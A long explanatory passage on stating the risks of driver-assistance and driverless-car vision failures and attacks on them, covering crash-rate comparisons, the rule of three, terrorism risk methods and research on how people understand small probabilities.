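With driver assistance, the crash rate also depends on the driver. Suppose a system misses a stopped vehicle once every 1,000 hours. If an attentive driver catches 99% of the misses, there will be one crash every 100,000 hours. If drivers relax and catch only 90%, there will be one every 10,000 hours, even though the vision system has not changed. A company that publishes the lower crash rate to show how good its system is may encourage drivers to pay less attention, which would raise the rate.

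The human crash rate used for comparison needs just as much care. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system used mostly on motorways will look good against an average for all roads. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, while companies may have to report theirs. A fair comparison would match the roads, the weather and the severity of the crashes.

A crash rate matched in this way is close to what someone needs when deciding whether to take a driverless taxi, because it includes crashes from every cause. It is much less useful for judging the risk to a child getting off a school bus.

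### Have there been real attacks?

People can deceive a car on a public road for different reasons. Researchers do it to demonstrate a weakness, usually under controlled conditions. The wrapped Toyota at Def Con was also a demonstration, though it targeted a roadside camera rather than another car. Holding up a fake stop sign to film a driverless taxi's reaction is a prank, but it is also an adversarial attack. Most drivers who worry about attacks are thinking of someone who alters what cars see in order to cause harm.

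In its accounts of the poor-visibility crashes and the phantom braking, NHTSA mentions glare, airborne obscurants and shadows, but no attacker. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried an attack. A driver whose car braked for a phantom object would file the same complaint whether an attacker or a shadow had caused it. A successful hiding attack would be even harder to spot, because the driver would have no reason to think the car had missed anything. After a crash, the police would probably conclude that the driver ran the sign.

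The strength of the evidence from having no confirmed attacks depends on what share of attacks investigators would recognise. If they recognised one in 100, there would be a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that 300 attacks had all gone unnoticed, so the lack of a confirmed case could not rule out a hundred or more. If they recognised half, there would be only about a 3% chance that five attacks had all gone unnoticed, so the lack of a confirmed case would be good evidence that there had been very few.

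Nobody has published a recognition rate, and the true rate is probably closer to the low figure. To identify an attack, an investigator would need the camera images from just before the error and would have to inspect the sign before anyone cleaned or replaced it. Tesla could not consistently identify even the crashes in which its own system was on.

There is still reason to expect few malicious attacks, because anyone who wants to cause a crash at a junction has cruder methods that work on every driver, while an attack on a vision system may affect only some models. That could change as more cars drive without a person who can correct the car's response to a false sign.

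### What a notice should put first

The known harm comes from ordinary errors and unexplained failures. NHTSA's poor-visibility investigation alone covers nine crashes and one death, although the agency has not yet decided how far the system was to blame. A notice should therefore begin with the conditions in which the system is known to fail and give them most of the space. For a camera-based driver-assistance system, it should say that glare, fog and dust can stop the car from detecting a vehicle ahead, and that the car may not warn the driver in time. For a driverless taxi, it should list temporary arrangements such as closed lanes and police hand signals near the top, although passengers can do little about them.

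Deliberate attacks deserve a sentence or two further down. No crash has been traced to one, but the record is poor at revealing them, and a weakness in one car is likely to be present in every car running the same software. A long passage about attackers would do more harm than leaving them out, because it would draw attention to the danger with the least evidence behind it and away from the low sun that drivers will meet on the way to work.

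If researchers show that an attack works reliably on a particular model, or investigators confirm one on a public road, the company should tell that model's owners directly and move the attack warning above the others until it has tested a fix.

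## Can the chance of a failure or an attack be stated as a number?

A company can estimate how often its cars make ordinary errors by counting the errors in testing and dividing by the miles driven. This works well for frequent errors, but dangerous errors may be so rare that none occur during a test, and the company then has to describe a risk it has never observed.

### What a clean record proves

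Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a dangerous error on every mile, independent of the other miles. The chance that it completes n miles without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that still fits an error-free record, statisticians usually take the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large. This 95% upper bound for n trials without a failure is called the rule of three.

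A million miles without a failure is therefore compatible with a true rate of 3 per million miles, or with a much lower one. A car that fails once every 10 million miles would pass the same test about 90% of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes it from a car that never fails.

The bound assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any drug that apparently caused no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. If a carmaker's records catch only half of the errors, the bound for a million miles with no recorded error doubles to 6 per million. Records can easily miss such errors, because a car that fails to detect a sign has nothing to log, so somebody has to compare the log with the signs that were really there. The miles must also be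 varied, since a thousand trips past the same 50 signs reveal little about other signs.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials, and advises against using the rate of voluntary reports. A carmaker could do the same. Suppose owners report that a car mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign, but the error never occurred in 30,000 varied test trips. The company could put the upper bound at 1 in 10,000 trips instead of dividing complaints by cars sold. This method can overstate the frequency of a problem not seen in testing, especially after a small trial, but complaint counts rise and fall with press coverage.

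### How many miles a safety claim needs

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show how safe they are compared with human drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed to support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

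| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles in the first row again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%.

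Fleets have grown since then. At its 2025 pace of about two million miles a week, Waymo would reach 275 million miles in early 2027 but would need more than 80 years to reach 8.8 billion. The software also changes during that time, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

Kalra and Paddock treat the miles driven as the only evidence. A researcher who had revisited their calculation objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. The researcher argued that developers always take precautions that justify some confidence before a vehicle first drives, and test miles then add to that confidence. The researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. A company that relies on this argument should also publish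 its evidence from before the first drive, because readers cannot work it out from the number of miles.

Perception errors that hurt nobody are easier to measure than deaths because there are more of them. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 96 observed failures to estimate a rate to within 20%, whatever the rate is. At 3 failures in 10,000 trips, that takes 320,000 trips. A company that saw three failures in 10,000 trips could truthfully report "3 in 10,000", but the true rate might be from about 0.6 to 9 in 10,000.

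### What three runs can prove

The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for very small tests. With three trials it gives an upper limit of 100%, so the exact formula is necessary. At 95% confidence, an attack that failed in all three trials could still succeed up to 63% of the time, because 1 minus the cube root of 0.05 is 0.63. By the same reasoning, an attack that worked in all three could succeed as little as 37% of the time.

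These bounds apply to each of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried three times on production cars. They wrote that they could not calculate statistical significance for a single combination, because three identical results have no variance. The exact bound doesn't require variance, so it can be calculated for each combination, though it is very wide. Thirty failed attacks in a row would bring the upper bound below 10%, but the team could not do that many outdoor runs.

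Pooling the 84 failed runs would give an upper bound of less than 4% on the chance of success. This would be valid only if every combination had the same chance of success, but two combinations worked every time.

The upper bound also depends on the confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula for small medical trials partly because it lets researchers choose a level other than 95%. For three failed runs, the upper bound is 21% at 50% confidence and 78% at 99%. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components, so a carmaker could publish a reassuring bound by following a practice its engineers consider normal. Readers therefore need to see the confidence level next to the bound.

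### From miles to years to fleets

A rate per mile means little to most drivers, who think in trips or years. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car dangerously misreads a sign once every 10 million miles and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year. The chance of at least one dangerous misreading is about 12 in 10,000 over a year, 120 in 10,000 over ten years, and one in a million on a ten-mile trip.

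If a million people drive the same model, they cover 12 billion miles a year, and the maker should expect about 1,200 dangerous misreadings, or more than three a day. The risk to any one driver can still fairly be called "remote." If one misreading in 100 led to a crash, there would be about 12 crashes a year.

The fleet also lets the maker estimate the risk better than any owner can. Supporting a claim of no more than one dangerous misreading per 10 million miles requires 30 million miles without one. A single driver would need 2,500 years to cover that distance, but the million cars cover it in less than a day. The company can therefore learn the rate quickly if it can recognise the errors.

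An average over the whole fleet can still mislead. If all 1,200 misreadings happened to the 10% of owners who often drive on unlit rural roads, those owners would have a 1.2% chance of a misreading each year and about an 11% chance over ten years, while everyone else's chance would be zero. A company that knows the risk differs in this way should give separate figures for the two groups.

### Why attacks are different

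All of these calculations assume that future miles will resemble past ones. This is reasonable for errors caused by fog or faded paint, as long as the roads and the software stay much the same. But an attacker chooses when and where to act, and perhaps which model of car to target, so attacks can start after a long quiet period as soon as somebody finds a motive or a method to copy. A company whose fleet had driven a billion miles without an attack could use the rule of three to claim a rate of fewer than 3 attacks per billion miles. The claim would hold for that period if the company could have recognised an attack, but it would be a poor forecast.

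A driver's risk from an attack is the chance of meeting one, multiplied by the chance that it works on the driver's car and the chance that it causes harm if it works. This calculation holds as long as the second figure applies to the attacks the driver would actually meet and the third applies to attacks that have worked.

Published success rates cover only the second part. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They ran the tests at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park for safety, so the results don't measure harm. The same attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph, which gives the system far fewer chances to detect the sign.

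The main obstacle is the first part, how often drivers meet attacks. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an attack works 97% of the time and that one working attack in 100 causes harm. If one driver in 10,000 meets an attack each year, a driver's annual risk of harm is about one in a million. If only one driver in a billion meets an attack, the risk is about one in 100 billion. Cutting the success rate from 97% to 48.5% would only halve either risk, while the choice between these two guesses about how often drivers meet attacks changes the risk by a factor of 100,000. More laboratory work on success rates can't show which guess is closer.

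Some security methods assess these quantities separately. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing attacks on AI models, scores each attack by combining its success rate with its feasibility on the particular system and its likely impact. The score helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it does not give the yearly probability that a driver will be affected.

### Whether to estimate the chance of a deliberate act

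Specialists in terrorism have argued about this problem for years, and most of their methods start from a formula that combines threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reviewed more than 60 articles and reports and found that the literature still centres on these three quantities. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, arguing that every probability depends on what people currently know, and that in this respect an attack does not differ fundamentally from a natural hazard or an engineering failure. People who refuse to estimate the risk still have to make a decision, and anyone who spends money on protection has already made a rough guess about the threat.

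Governments publish such estimates. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places each risk, including terrorist and cyber attacks, in one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the 2023 edition, explains how officials weigh attackers' intent, attackers' capability and the vulnerability of targets to arrive at one percentage. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the results, and each score has a confidence rating. Each risk is defined as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", so the percentage applies to a specific event.

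A carmaker could copy several of these features, particularly the ranges and the defined scenarios. However, the bands can easily mislead. The government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious risks over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. A 5% chance is about 1% a year over the longer period and about 2.5% a year over the shorter one. Two risks with the same score can therefore have quite different annual chances, although the Cabinet Office describes the scale as allowing like-for-like comparison.

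The register also gives the chance that an event happens at all, which is far higher than the chance that it affects any one person. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a sign attack somewhere in the country within two years, and the attack would affect 1,000 of 30 million drivers. Each driver's chance of being affected would be about 1 in 600,000. A notice that quoted the 5% would be alarming, even though the figure was correct. The UK government wrote *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) for risk practitioners, including businesses, and points households to separate guidance.

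Numbers can also show how large a threat would have to be to change a decision. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* applies this test to the increase in US security spending after 2001. To be cost-effective, the extra measures would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, more than four a day. Similarly, if a carmaker were considering a £5 million fix against attacks that would each cause £1 million of harm, the fix would have to prevent five attacks to cover its cost. The carmaker may be able to judge whether it would do so without knowing the true frequency of attacks.

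The best-known criticism is Cox (2008), *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, which objects that the formula ignores correlations among the three quantities, that the resulting risks do not add up properly, and that the scores cannot show how best to divide a protection budget. The numbers are also subjective and ambiguous. A simple example shows the problem with correlations. Suppose an attack always fools one of two equally popular car models and never fools the other. Attackers know this, so each year they attack ten in every million drivers of the first model and none of the second. Across both models, the average threat is five per million and the average vulnerability is 50%, which multiply to 2.5 successful attacks per million drivers, half the true figure of five.

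In the published tests, two of the 30 combinations worked, a rate of 6.67%. But a person who had tried them in advance would discard the 28 that failed. The chance that an attack works, given that somebody chooses to use it, could then be close to 100% for the vulnerable car.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, base their argument on what attackers can learn. In their main example, an attacker has two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%, and a million lives are at stake. Conventional analysis predicts plan B, so the defender spends the whole budget on B and expects to save 540,000 lives. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it wouldn't and switch to A. A defender who had spread the budget over both plans would expect to save 576,000 lives.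 The 60% was a good estimate of B's chance of success, but it still led the defender to the wrong decision.

Publishing an estimate of how likely an attack is can also change that likelihood. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong. If they are unsure what would work and follow the ranking, it becomes accurate, but a random list would have been just as accurate. Brown and Cox recommend using a set of possible probabilities and choosing the protection that limits the worst expected loss across the set.

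This feedback matters less for road signs than for terrorism, because a teenager who puts a sticker on a sign has probably not read the carmaker's risk assessment. Some pranks may also happen often enough that they can be counted. The objection about missing information applies to both, since nobody has data on how many people would try to deceive a car, or why.

Car security engineers mostly avoid estimating the chance of an attack and instead rate the effort it requires. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes a rating based on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. Even effort is hard to reduce to one number. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) cites industry criticism that such ratings are inconsistent and often unrealistic, and a study of driving models that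 concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort. It also notes that the car industry's security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, does not separate the effort of devising an attack from the effort of repeating it, although smart-card certifiers do. An attack that took a university laboratory months to develop could therefore get a reassuring rating even if it were easy to copy.

The US FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) goes further, stating that "it is not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident" from historical data or modelling, as quoted by Censinet, a risk-management company. For devices already on sale, the FDA suggests that makers without data on the probability of harm assume the worst case or set the probability to 1, according to RegDesk, a regulatory information service. That rule is sensible for deciding what to repair, but it would be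 a bad basis for a public notice because readers would mistake a planning assumption for a forecast.

### Which numbers a company can support

A company can justify a rate for ordinary errors if it has counted enough of them on the finished product. It needs to give the rate with a denominator, the driving conditions, the software version and a range. For an error that has never occurred in testing, the company can state an upper bound, along with the number of trials and the confidence level. It can also convert the rate into a driver's chance per year and an expected number of events across the fleet, and it should publish both if it calls the risk remote. A company can compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers after tens of millions of well-matched miles. Almost no company today can justify a claim of 20% fewer deaths unless it has strong evidence besides miles driven.

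For attacks, a company can report test results for the specific attacks and conditions it tested. If its car displayed the correct sign on all 60 drives past altered signs, it can report that result and add that it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5% for those attacks in those conditions. It can also state how many confirmed attacks on its cars it knows of, how many miles the cars have covered, and how it looks for attacks. None of this supports a figure for the chance that a driver will meet an attack next year. The company may need a rough range for that chance for planning, and could publish the range with its date and reasoning, but should not present it as a measurement.

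Combining accidental errors and errors caused by attacks in a single percentage would be worse than giving no figure for attacks, because readers could not tell how much of the total the company had counted and how much it had guessed.

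## How do people understand very small probabilities?

In the earlier example, an owner's car has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of dangerously misreading a sign each year. The carmaker could describe that risk accurately with a word, a fraction, a percentage or a picture, but each would give owners quite a different idea of its size. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied such differences for decades, but nearly all of their evidence concerns health risks, such as the side effects of medicines, and almost none concerns cars.

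### Thinking about the outcome instead of the odds

People judging a danger tend to think much more about how bad it would be than about how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) named this tendency and argued that it is strongest when the outcome is frightening. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of either a $20 penalty or a painful but not dangerous electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

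Sunstein's own experiment gave less clear results. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, raised the average payment from about $71 to $194. When he described it in gruesome terms, the average rose from about $133 to $241, a proportionally smaller increase. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The students did respond to the numbers, but their average payments rose by much less than tenfold in both cases.

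These payments were hypothetical, and people may do better with real ones. Sunstein notes that car prices reflect differences in the chance of serious harm in a crash. But car buyers can compare several models, while the reader of a notice usually has one figure and nothing to compare it with.

Neglect of probability can also make people ignore a risk. Sunstein describes insurance experiments in which people would pay little or nothing to insure against a loss if its probability was below some threshold, and far more than the insurance was worth if it was above. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that their chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 (1 in 4 million) per trip. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, that adds up to about 1 in 100. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) reports that people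 on average underestimate risks that build up through repetition.

### Telling one tiny number from another

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Sunstein reports that the average amount people would pay for insurance was the same whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The average was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

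Each participant saw only one of the figures. Most educated people know that 1 in 100,000 is a larger risk than 1 in a million, but someone who sees either figure alone can't tell whether it is large. Seeing both helps less than one might expect. In a British study that Sunstein cites, over 40% of respondents would pay the same for very different reductions in the risk of death. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

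Kunreuther and his co-authors concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge how safe a chemical plant is, and they tested comparisons with deaths in car accidents. A carmaker that cuts its misreading rate from 12 to 1.2 in 10,000 should therefore not expect owners to worry ten times less. Owners who see only the new figure will probably react much as they would have to the old one.

### Words and numbers

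Medicine leaflets in Europe use frequency words with official meanings. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (Vromans, Pauws and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the European Commission's scale. A "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, an "uncommon" one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a "rare" one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A risk of 12 in 10,000 is therefore "uncommon", just above the limit for "rare".

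Readers do not know the scale behind words such as "rare", and they guess far too high. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 120 patients taking cholesterol-lowering statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18.0% on average, while those who read the equivalent number put it at 2.1%. For "common", the averages were 34.2% and 8.1%. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and also found that readers of frequency words overestimated the risk of side effects.

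Even an average estimate of 2.1% is too high, because a rare side effect on the Commission's scale affects at most 0.1% of people. But most patients given the number may have been about right. If 96 people in 100 answered 0.1% and the other four answered 50%, the average would be 2.1%. A few high answers can't explain the 18% average among patients given the word "rare", because more than a third of them would have had to answer 50%.

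Putting a number beside a word reduces the overestimate but does not remove it. Vromans and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who read both gave lower estimates than people who read the word alone. But in a 339-person trial that Yang and colleagues describe, people who read a word with a numerical range gave higher estimates than people who read the range alone for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel in the trial. Four of these differences were statistically significant. Giving the number alone is therefore best for accuracy.

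Vromans and colleagues also tested whether tailoring a risk to the reader affects how people estimate it. They showed 141 people who had had cancer either general statements or statements about people of their own age and sex. The tailored statements led to higher and less accurate estimates, but only when the risk was described in words alone. This suggests that if a carmaker warns owners who often drive on unlit rural roads that their risk is above average, the warning should include a number.

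People do understand from words like "rare" and "uncommon" that a side effect is unlikely. In a survey of 1,003 English adults, only 5.8% thought a "rare" side effect was likely or very likely to affect them, and only 8.1% thought so of an "uncommon" one. But a patient can think a side effect has an 18% chance and still call it unlikely. These words are enough for someone who needs only a rough idea of the risk, but not for someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a bus.

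Probability words also confuse people outside medicine. *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019) tested how 924 people read the probability words used in American intelligence reports.

### "1 in 833" or "12 in 10,000"

Experiments have found that people judge a risk to be larger when it is written as "1 in X" than when the same risk is written with a larger numerator. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), people judged a risk of 1 in 200 to be bigger and more alarming than one of 5 in 1,000. A chance of 1 in 833 may therefore seem larger than 12 in 10,000, though the two are almost exactly equal. Readers who looked mainly at the numerator and overlooked the denominator would make the opposite mistake.

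*"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) explains the apparent contradiction. People typically overlook denominators when they compare two fractions side by side, whereas the "1 in X" effect appears when they judge a single fraction. Someone reading a notice about one risk judges a single fraction, but someone reading a list of risks compares several, so every risk in the list should have the same denominator.

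Sirota and his co-authors asked 975 people to imagine trips on which they might catch a disease. Some read, for example, that their chance of malaria was 1 in 13, and others read the same chance as 7 in 91. When asked to give the risk as a number, people who read "1 in X" overestimated it by 6.0 percentage points on average, and the others by 3.5. People with better number skills were more accurate, but the format affected them just as much.

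The effect is real but modest. Only one of the four experiments with a numerical answer scale found a statistically significant difference on its own, though the four combined did. People who read "1 in X" were slightly more inclined to cancel the trip, which the researchers treat as a proof of concept because the trip was hypothetical. The smallest risk in the study was 1.2%, ten times the 1 in 833 risk in the car example, so the size of the effect at that lower risk is unknown.

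Doctors often use the "1 in X" format. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2017) asked 131 British family doctors how they would describe a risk to a pregnant patient, and 80.4% of their choices were "1 in X" (*Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios*). It was also the most common numerical format on the National Health Service website. A carmaker that copied its notice from medical leaflets would also copy the problem with this format.

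The fullest account of the research comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that reviewed studies of how to present health figures to the public. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) drew on 161 articles published up to 2020. It found strong evidence that a risk seems larger as "1 in X" than as a percentage or a rate out of 100 or 1,000, although six of the better findings showed no such effect. It found no difference in apparent size between percentages and rates, so "0.12%" and "12 in 10,000" should look equally large.

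Percentages are less safe to print than frequencies, because small percentages are easy to get wrong. One example in the review equates a 1% chance with 10 in 100. A bare percentage can also leave out what it is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who write medical decision aids, objects to "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it does not mention who is at risk. The guide recommends giving a group and a period, as in "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". For the car, this means "12 in 10,000 drivers a year".

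Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, checked 35 recommendations from an international group on decision aids against 1,119 findings. They found strong support for using consistent denominators and for avoiding frequency words, "1 in X" and relative risks. A company gives only a relative risk if it announces that an update "halves the risk" without adding that the risk fell from 12 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. None of the findings contradicted a recommendation, but many recommendations had little evidence behind them.

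Most of this research measures what people think just after reading. Ancker and colleagues found moderate or strong evidence of an effect on behaviour or intentions only for the "1 in X" format, anecdotes, and whether the text presents a gain or a loss. A company that replaces "rare" with a good number can therefore expect customers to understand the risk better, but has little basis for predicting that they will drive differently.

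### One red dot in a million

In April 2021, US health authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a serious clotting condition in about 6.8 million doses. Two days later, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues began an experiment with 1,052 people, which they describe in *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* (2022). All the participants read about the pause, and half also scrolled through a picture of a million dots, one of them red.

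Participants rated how much the news had put them off the vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.66 without the dots and 0.53 with them. It made little difference whether the text gave the risk as "6 people", "6 in 6.8 million" or "0.0001%". In a second experiment with 851 people, the averages were 0.63 and 0.52. The dots reduced the increase in aversion but did not come close to preventing it.

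The risk in this experiment was one in a million, or 0.0001%. In a 2025 paper, Fansher and other colleagues gave it as about 0.000001%, which is 1 in 100 million. This error in a paper on communicating risk is a good reason to give very small risks as counts.

The result seems to conflict with Ancker and colleagues' conclusion that adding this kind of picture to a rate does not change how large the risk seems. But the studies they reviewed mostly concerned much larger risks. Fansher and colleagues suggest that scrolling through the dots may have shown people how big a million is, which would matter much less for a risk of 4 in 100. Their experiment also measured aversion to a vaccine, not estimates of a probability.

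Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people see a risk as larger when a picture shows only those affected. Twelve coloured dots alone would make the car's risk look larger than the same 12 in a field of 10,000 dots, which would fit on one page.

### Comparisons with everyday risks

If people need context to make sense of a tiny number, a company could compare it with a risk they already know. At the 2013 US crash rate, 10,000 cars each driven 12,000 miles a year would have about 230 reported crashes a year. If one dangerous misreading in 100 caused a crash, as in the earlier example, misread signs would cause about one crash every eight years among the same cars. Comparing the 230 crashes with the 12 misreadings would be wrong, since most misreadings do no harm.

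*Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy* (Richter, Giroldi and colleagues, 2025) reports on discussion groups with eight Dutch family doctors, 11 experts and six people who had difficulty with health information. The doctors found it helpful to compare the odds of a medical outcome with those of a car accident, while the patients found it confusing. The groups were too small to settle whether such comparisons help, but they show that the person who writes one may misjudge how useful it is to readers.

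Comparing a risk with other risks does not always reassure people. Ancker and colleagues report that people judged a risk to be larger and more worrying when they saw it on a scale with other risks than when they read it as "1 in X". The scale was logarithmic, with each step ten times the last, so tiny risks did not look as small as they were.

A comparison can also seem to belittle the reader's concern. Sunstein describes the view that people care whether they chose a risk, whether they can control it and who else bears it. A car owner who reads that a misread sign is less dangerous than a skiing holiday may reply that they chose the holiday. Sunstein thinks these concerns explain less of the public's disagreement with experts than probability neglect does, but the owner has not made an arithmetic mistake. It is unclear how often readers take offence, since the patients in the Dutch groups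 complained of confusion, not condescension. Comparing the car with an older version of itself, or with cars that have no sign recognition, would avoid most of the problem.

### Ranges and "we do not know"

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, using facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of figures. This suggests that a company reporting 3 failures in 10,000 trips can add the range, about 0.6 to 9 in 10,000, without losing much of its customers' trust. It also favours "between 0.6 and 9 in 10,000" over "3 in 10,000, though this is uncertain".

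Research on health risks offers little evidence about how ways of showing uncertainty affect people's trust, behaviour or intentions. Among more than 460 findings, Ancker and colleagues list only five on trust and one on behaviour or intentions. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues conclude that the subject needs more research.

A range may also make a risk seem larger. In an experiment by Viscusi that Sunstein describes, people received a high and a low estimate of a danger, one from government and the other from industry. They gave more weight to the high estimate, whichever source it came from. Readers of "between 0.6 and 9 in 10,000" might similarly remember the 9. This is an inference, because Viscusi's participants saw conflicting estimates from two sources rather than a range from one. The company could make this less likely by giving its best estimate before the range.

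Saying that no estimate exists admits more uncertainty than giving a range. European medicine leaflets can already do this, because the Commission's scale includes "not known" for side effects whose frequency cannot be estimated from the available data. A carmaker could use the same wording for deliberate attacks. Van der Bles and colleagues always gave readers a number with the uncertainty, so their results do not show how much trust a company would lose by giving no number.

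### One risk written six ways

The table applies this evidence to the risk of 12 in 10,000 a year.

| Wording | Likely effect on readers | Why the prediction could fail |
|---|---|---|
| "An uncommon risk" | Estimates many times too high on average | Most people may still conclude, correctly, that it is unlikely to happen to them |
| "12 in 10,000 drivers a year" | Estimates closest to the truth on average | Most experiments used larger risks, and some readers may treat this one as zero |
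| "A 0.12% chance each year" | Seems about as large as 12 in 10,000 | Readers may misplace the decimal point |
| "1 in 833 drivers a year" | Seems larger and more worrying than 12 in 10,000 | Sirota and colleagues tested no risk below 1.2% |
| 10,000 dots, 12 of them coloured | Seems the same as the number or somewhat smaller | The vaccine experiment, which found the clearest benefit, used a million dots |
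| "1 in a million on a ten-mile trip" | Many readers will treat it as zero | Frequent drivers may work out the yearly risk |

The last wording, which gives the same risk per trip instead of per year, is as accurate as the others. A company that wanted to play down the risk could use it without printing anything false, and a campaigner who wanted to play up the risk could use "1 in 833". The yearly figure out of 10,000 does the least to make the risk seem smaller or larger.

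The company could also state the figure positively by writing that 9,988 in 10,000 drivers will have no dangerous misreading this year. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which everybody took a dummy pill. Among people who had read the usual negative wording about side effects, 54.5% blamed the pill for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who had read a positive version. Expecting a headache can help bring one on, but a driver's expectations can't make a camera misread a sign. A driver-assistance notice with only the positive wording therefore wouldn't have that benefit, and it might encourage drivers to stop checking the signs.

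### What may not carry over to cars

The findings about formats will probably hold for cars, because they seem to depend on how people read words and fractions rather than on illness. Sirota and colleagues note that the "1 in X" effect also appears with good outcomes, such as winning a lottery. The exact figures are less likely to hold, because a reader who puts a "rare" side effect at 18% may be drawing on experience of medicines and might give a very different figure for a "rare" error in a car.

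Patients and drivers also use risk information for different purposes. Patients usually read about a side effect to decide whether to take a drug, and once they have taken it they can often do little to change the odds. A supervising driver can prevent most of the harm from a misread sign by looking at the road. Lower worry was a good result in the vaccine experiment because the vaccine's benefits greatly outweighed the risk, but it could be a bad result for a driver who needs to stay alert. A carmaker therefore should not adopt a picture just because it calmed people thinking about a vaccine. The medical evidence is a closer match for passengers in a driverless taxi, who have to choose whether to ride.

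Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, even though the second policy also covers terrorism. Terrorism is easier to picture than "all causes". A notice that mentions people altering signs to deceive cars could similarly make owners worry more about attacks than about all sign-reading errors combined.

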